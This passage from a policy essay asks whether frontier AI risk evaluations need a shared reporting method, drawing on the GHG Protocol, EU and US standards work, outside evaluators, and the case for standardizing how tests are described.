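So far, the standards focus on high-risk systems. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 in development, including one on risk management. CEN-CENELEC adopted a standard for companies' internal procedures on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. In June, CEN's catalogue entry, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), marked it "Not Harmonized", so following it didn't yet bring the legal presumption.

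| Effort | What it standardizes | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Descriptions of chemical and biological benchmarks | Voluntary research proposal |
| AILuminate | Hazard categories, prompts and grading for chat systems | Voluntary industry benchmark |
| Frontier Model Forum | Advice on testing, thresholds and reporting | Voluntary industry guidance |
| NIST and CAISSI | How to run and report tests | Voluntary, mostly drafts |
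| International network | How outside evaluators run automated tests | Voluntary government guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 22989 | Management procedures and definitions | Voluntary international standards |
| CEN and CENELEC | Company procedures, mainly for high-risk systems | Legal effect once the Commission publishes a reference |

California's SB 53 is less specific. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but it doesn't specify which ones, so a shared method could qualify.

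### How far the Protocol's conditions hold

The Protocol succeeded partly because companies wanted a ready-made method, governments had not written one, and WRI and WBCSD recruited users and tested drafts with them.

AI developers have some reason to want a single method, since the largest must report in California, New York and the EU. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes one standard that would serve all three for models developers run internally. But demand for a shared method is weaker than it was for emissions. Holcim couldn't state its emissions without choosing a method, whereas a developer can comply with the EU Code by describing a risk as "moderate". Those who read the reports, such as insurers and regulators, need a shared method most.

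There are also far fewer companies to report AI risk than emissions. Thousands use the Protocol, whereas the EU Code's safety chapter was meant for 5 to 15 developers. A group that small could agree quickly, but each member would have a lot of influence over the text, and the method would lose much of its value if one leading developer rejected it.

Companies that report emissions needed written rules to calculate their own because nobody could visit them all. There are few frontier AI developers, so a few outside evaluators could instead test every frontier model in the same way, as FAR.AI did with four. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters switched off, and compared them with leading models from other developers. METR has gone further by working with Anthropic's internal data. Outside testing produces comparable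 results without an agreement among developers, but it depends on each developer granting similar access and letting the evaluator publish.

Governments are divided, as they were over emissions accounting, but they are more active this time. The EU and several American states have written disclosure rules, while the US federal government has moved much of its testing out of public view. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an executive order from June 2026 sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days' access to any model above a secret threshold before releasing it to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models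 remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it.

Some secrecy is unavoidable because published test questions can leak into training data, so Scale and MLCommons keep questions private. A secret threshold is harder to defend, because outsiders can't check whether officials applied it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead. These centres have security clearance and don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

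No organization is an obvious choice to bring everyone together. The Frontier Model Forum's members would use the method, but they are also the companies that would have to report. CAISSI has government backing, but it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems and now reports informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CEN and CENELEC have a legal mandate, but a complaint to the European Ombudsman questioned the transparency of their AI work and the range of experts involved. The closest match for WRI and WBCSD would be an alliance between the Forum and independent evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, though the evaluators also have an interest, since stricter testing rules would bring them more work.

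Trials have begun, but mostly without the people who would have to use the method. Before STREAM was published, five people used a near-final version to grade two safety reports, and the team then clarified the wording. Companies tried out the Protocol, and a developer could do the same with STREAM by drafting its next safety report with the three-page template.

### The case for writing a method now

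GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that developers increasingly rely on safeguards to limit biological risk, but there is no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards work, how they compare or how much stronger they should get as models improve. It makes seven recommendations towards a common standard. If regulators have to approve or question releases before one exists, they will still use some standard, probably the developer's own.

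Delay also makes agreement harder. Developers run the same tests on successive models to track progress. If they switch tests, they can't compare new results with old ones, and the longer they have used their own tests, the more results this affects. For example, the 59% that OpenAI reported for o1 and o3 can't be compared with scores on SecureBio's harder virology test, so SecureBio had to test both models again. Retesting is possible only while the old models are still available.

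Supporters can also point out that a method doesn't have to be good at first. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes insurance against cyberattacks as still in its infancy but already useful for analysing risks and rewarding companies that improve their security. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to correct it. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a similar approach for their delayed AI standards. If a draft wins enough support in consultation, they can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

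The Protocol's history supports only part of this argument. GHG Protocol added a Scope 3 Standard in 2011 and new Scope 2 guidance in 2015. But the boundary options that let BP and Shell count their joint ventures differently in 2004 will remain until at least late 2028. Adding to a rough method is much easier than removing an option that companies use.

### The case for waiting

The European Commission is delaying technical standards for general-purpose AI models so that it can first test the Code of Practice, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. In the meantime, developers report detailed evaluation results to the AI Office under the Code, so officials can learn which details help them judge a risk. Other standard setters will learn much less, since most of those reports stay confidential.

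The strongest reason to wait is that AI is changing quickly. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission asked for its AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. METR found that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, a standard that takes three years to write would come out when models can complete tasks about a thousand times as long as when work on it began.

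Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In comments on NIST's January draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each succeed in 50% of attempts on a set of tasks, so that a standard based only on accuracy would treat them as equally dangerous. One always solves the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. An attacker who can try five times would succeed with the erratic model about 97% of the time on any task (1 − 0.5⁵), but would never succeed with the consistent model on the half it can't do.

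A fixed measure also encourages gaming. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Measurement can be distorted without fraud, too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score and away from those they want to measure.

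NIST has worked on both shared and customized methods. It has developed a statistical method for expressing the uncertainty in benchmark scores, which it tried on 22 models and which any evaluator could adopt. In August 2026 it also published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft procedure for building customized assessments, because it considers AI's uses too varied for one approach. NIST also runs a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

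If a legislature wrote an early measure into law, that kind of caution could easily disappear. Companies would build their procedures around the measure, investors would treat it as a measure of safety, and anyone wanting to replace it would have to persuade lawmakers as well as scientists.

### Describing tests before calculating risk

These objections are strong against a standard risk figure but much weaker against a standard way of describing tests. A rule requiring the single-answer virology test would have gone out of date with o3. Requiring developers to state the answer format, the number of runs and the experts' scores would still work after they switched to a harder test.

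McCaslin and colleagues take this course and cite a precedent in medicine. The CONSORT guidelines list what researchers should report about a clinical trial, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. They don't prescribe which drug to test or how large an effect would justify using it. Readers can still compare trials more easily because they can see where the designs differ.

The international network's guidance recommends that evaluators grade answers by the same criteria whenever they compare models, but it allows different prompts for each model when the aim is to find its full ability. Evaluators could therefore standardize grading first and leave elicitation methods open, as long as they record what they tried. That would preserve the incentive to find better ways of bringing out a model's abilities.

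A disclosure rule could require such descriptions soon. New York's new AI office could add them to its reporting requirements, and the EU could eventually use a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Either could cite a dated edition, so that officials would have to approve each revision before it applied. Developers could give dangerous details to an independent body instead of publishing them, as STREAM already allows.

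This would not let an insurer calculate a premium or a legislature set a limit on expected harm. It might even make developers' results look less comparable, because readers would see how much the tests differ. Developers could also treat a completed checklist as proof of safety, despite the STREAM team's warning.

But it would reduce the penalty for careful testing, because readers could see when a developer that scored higher than a competitor on a test of dangerous knowledge had also spent far more hours on elicitation.
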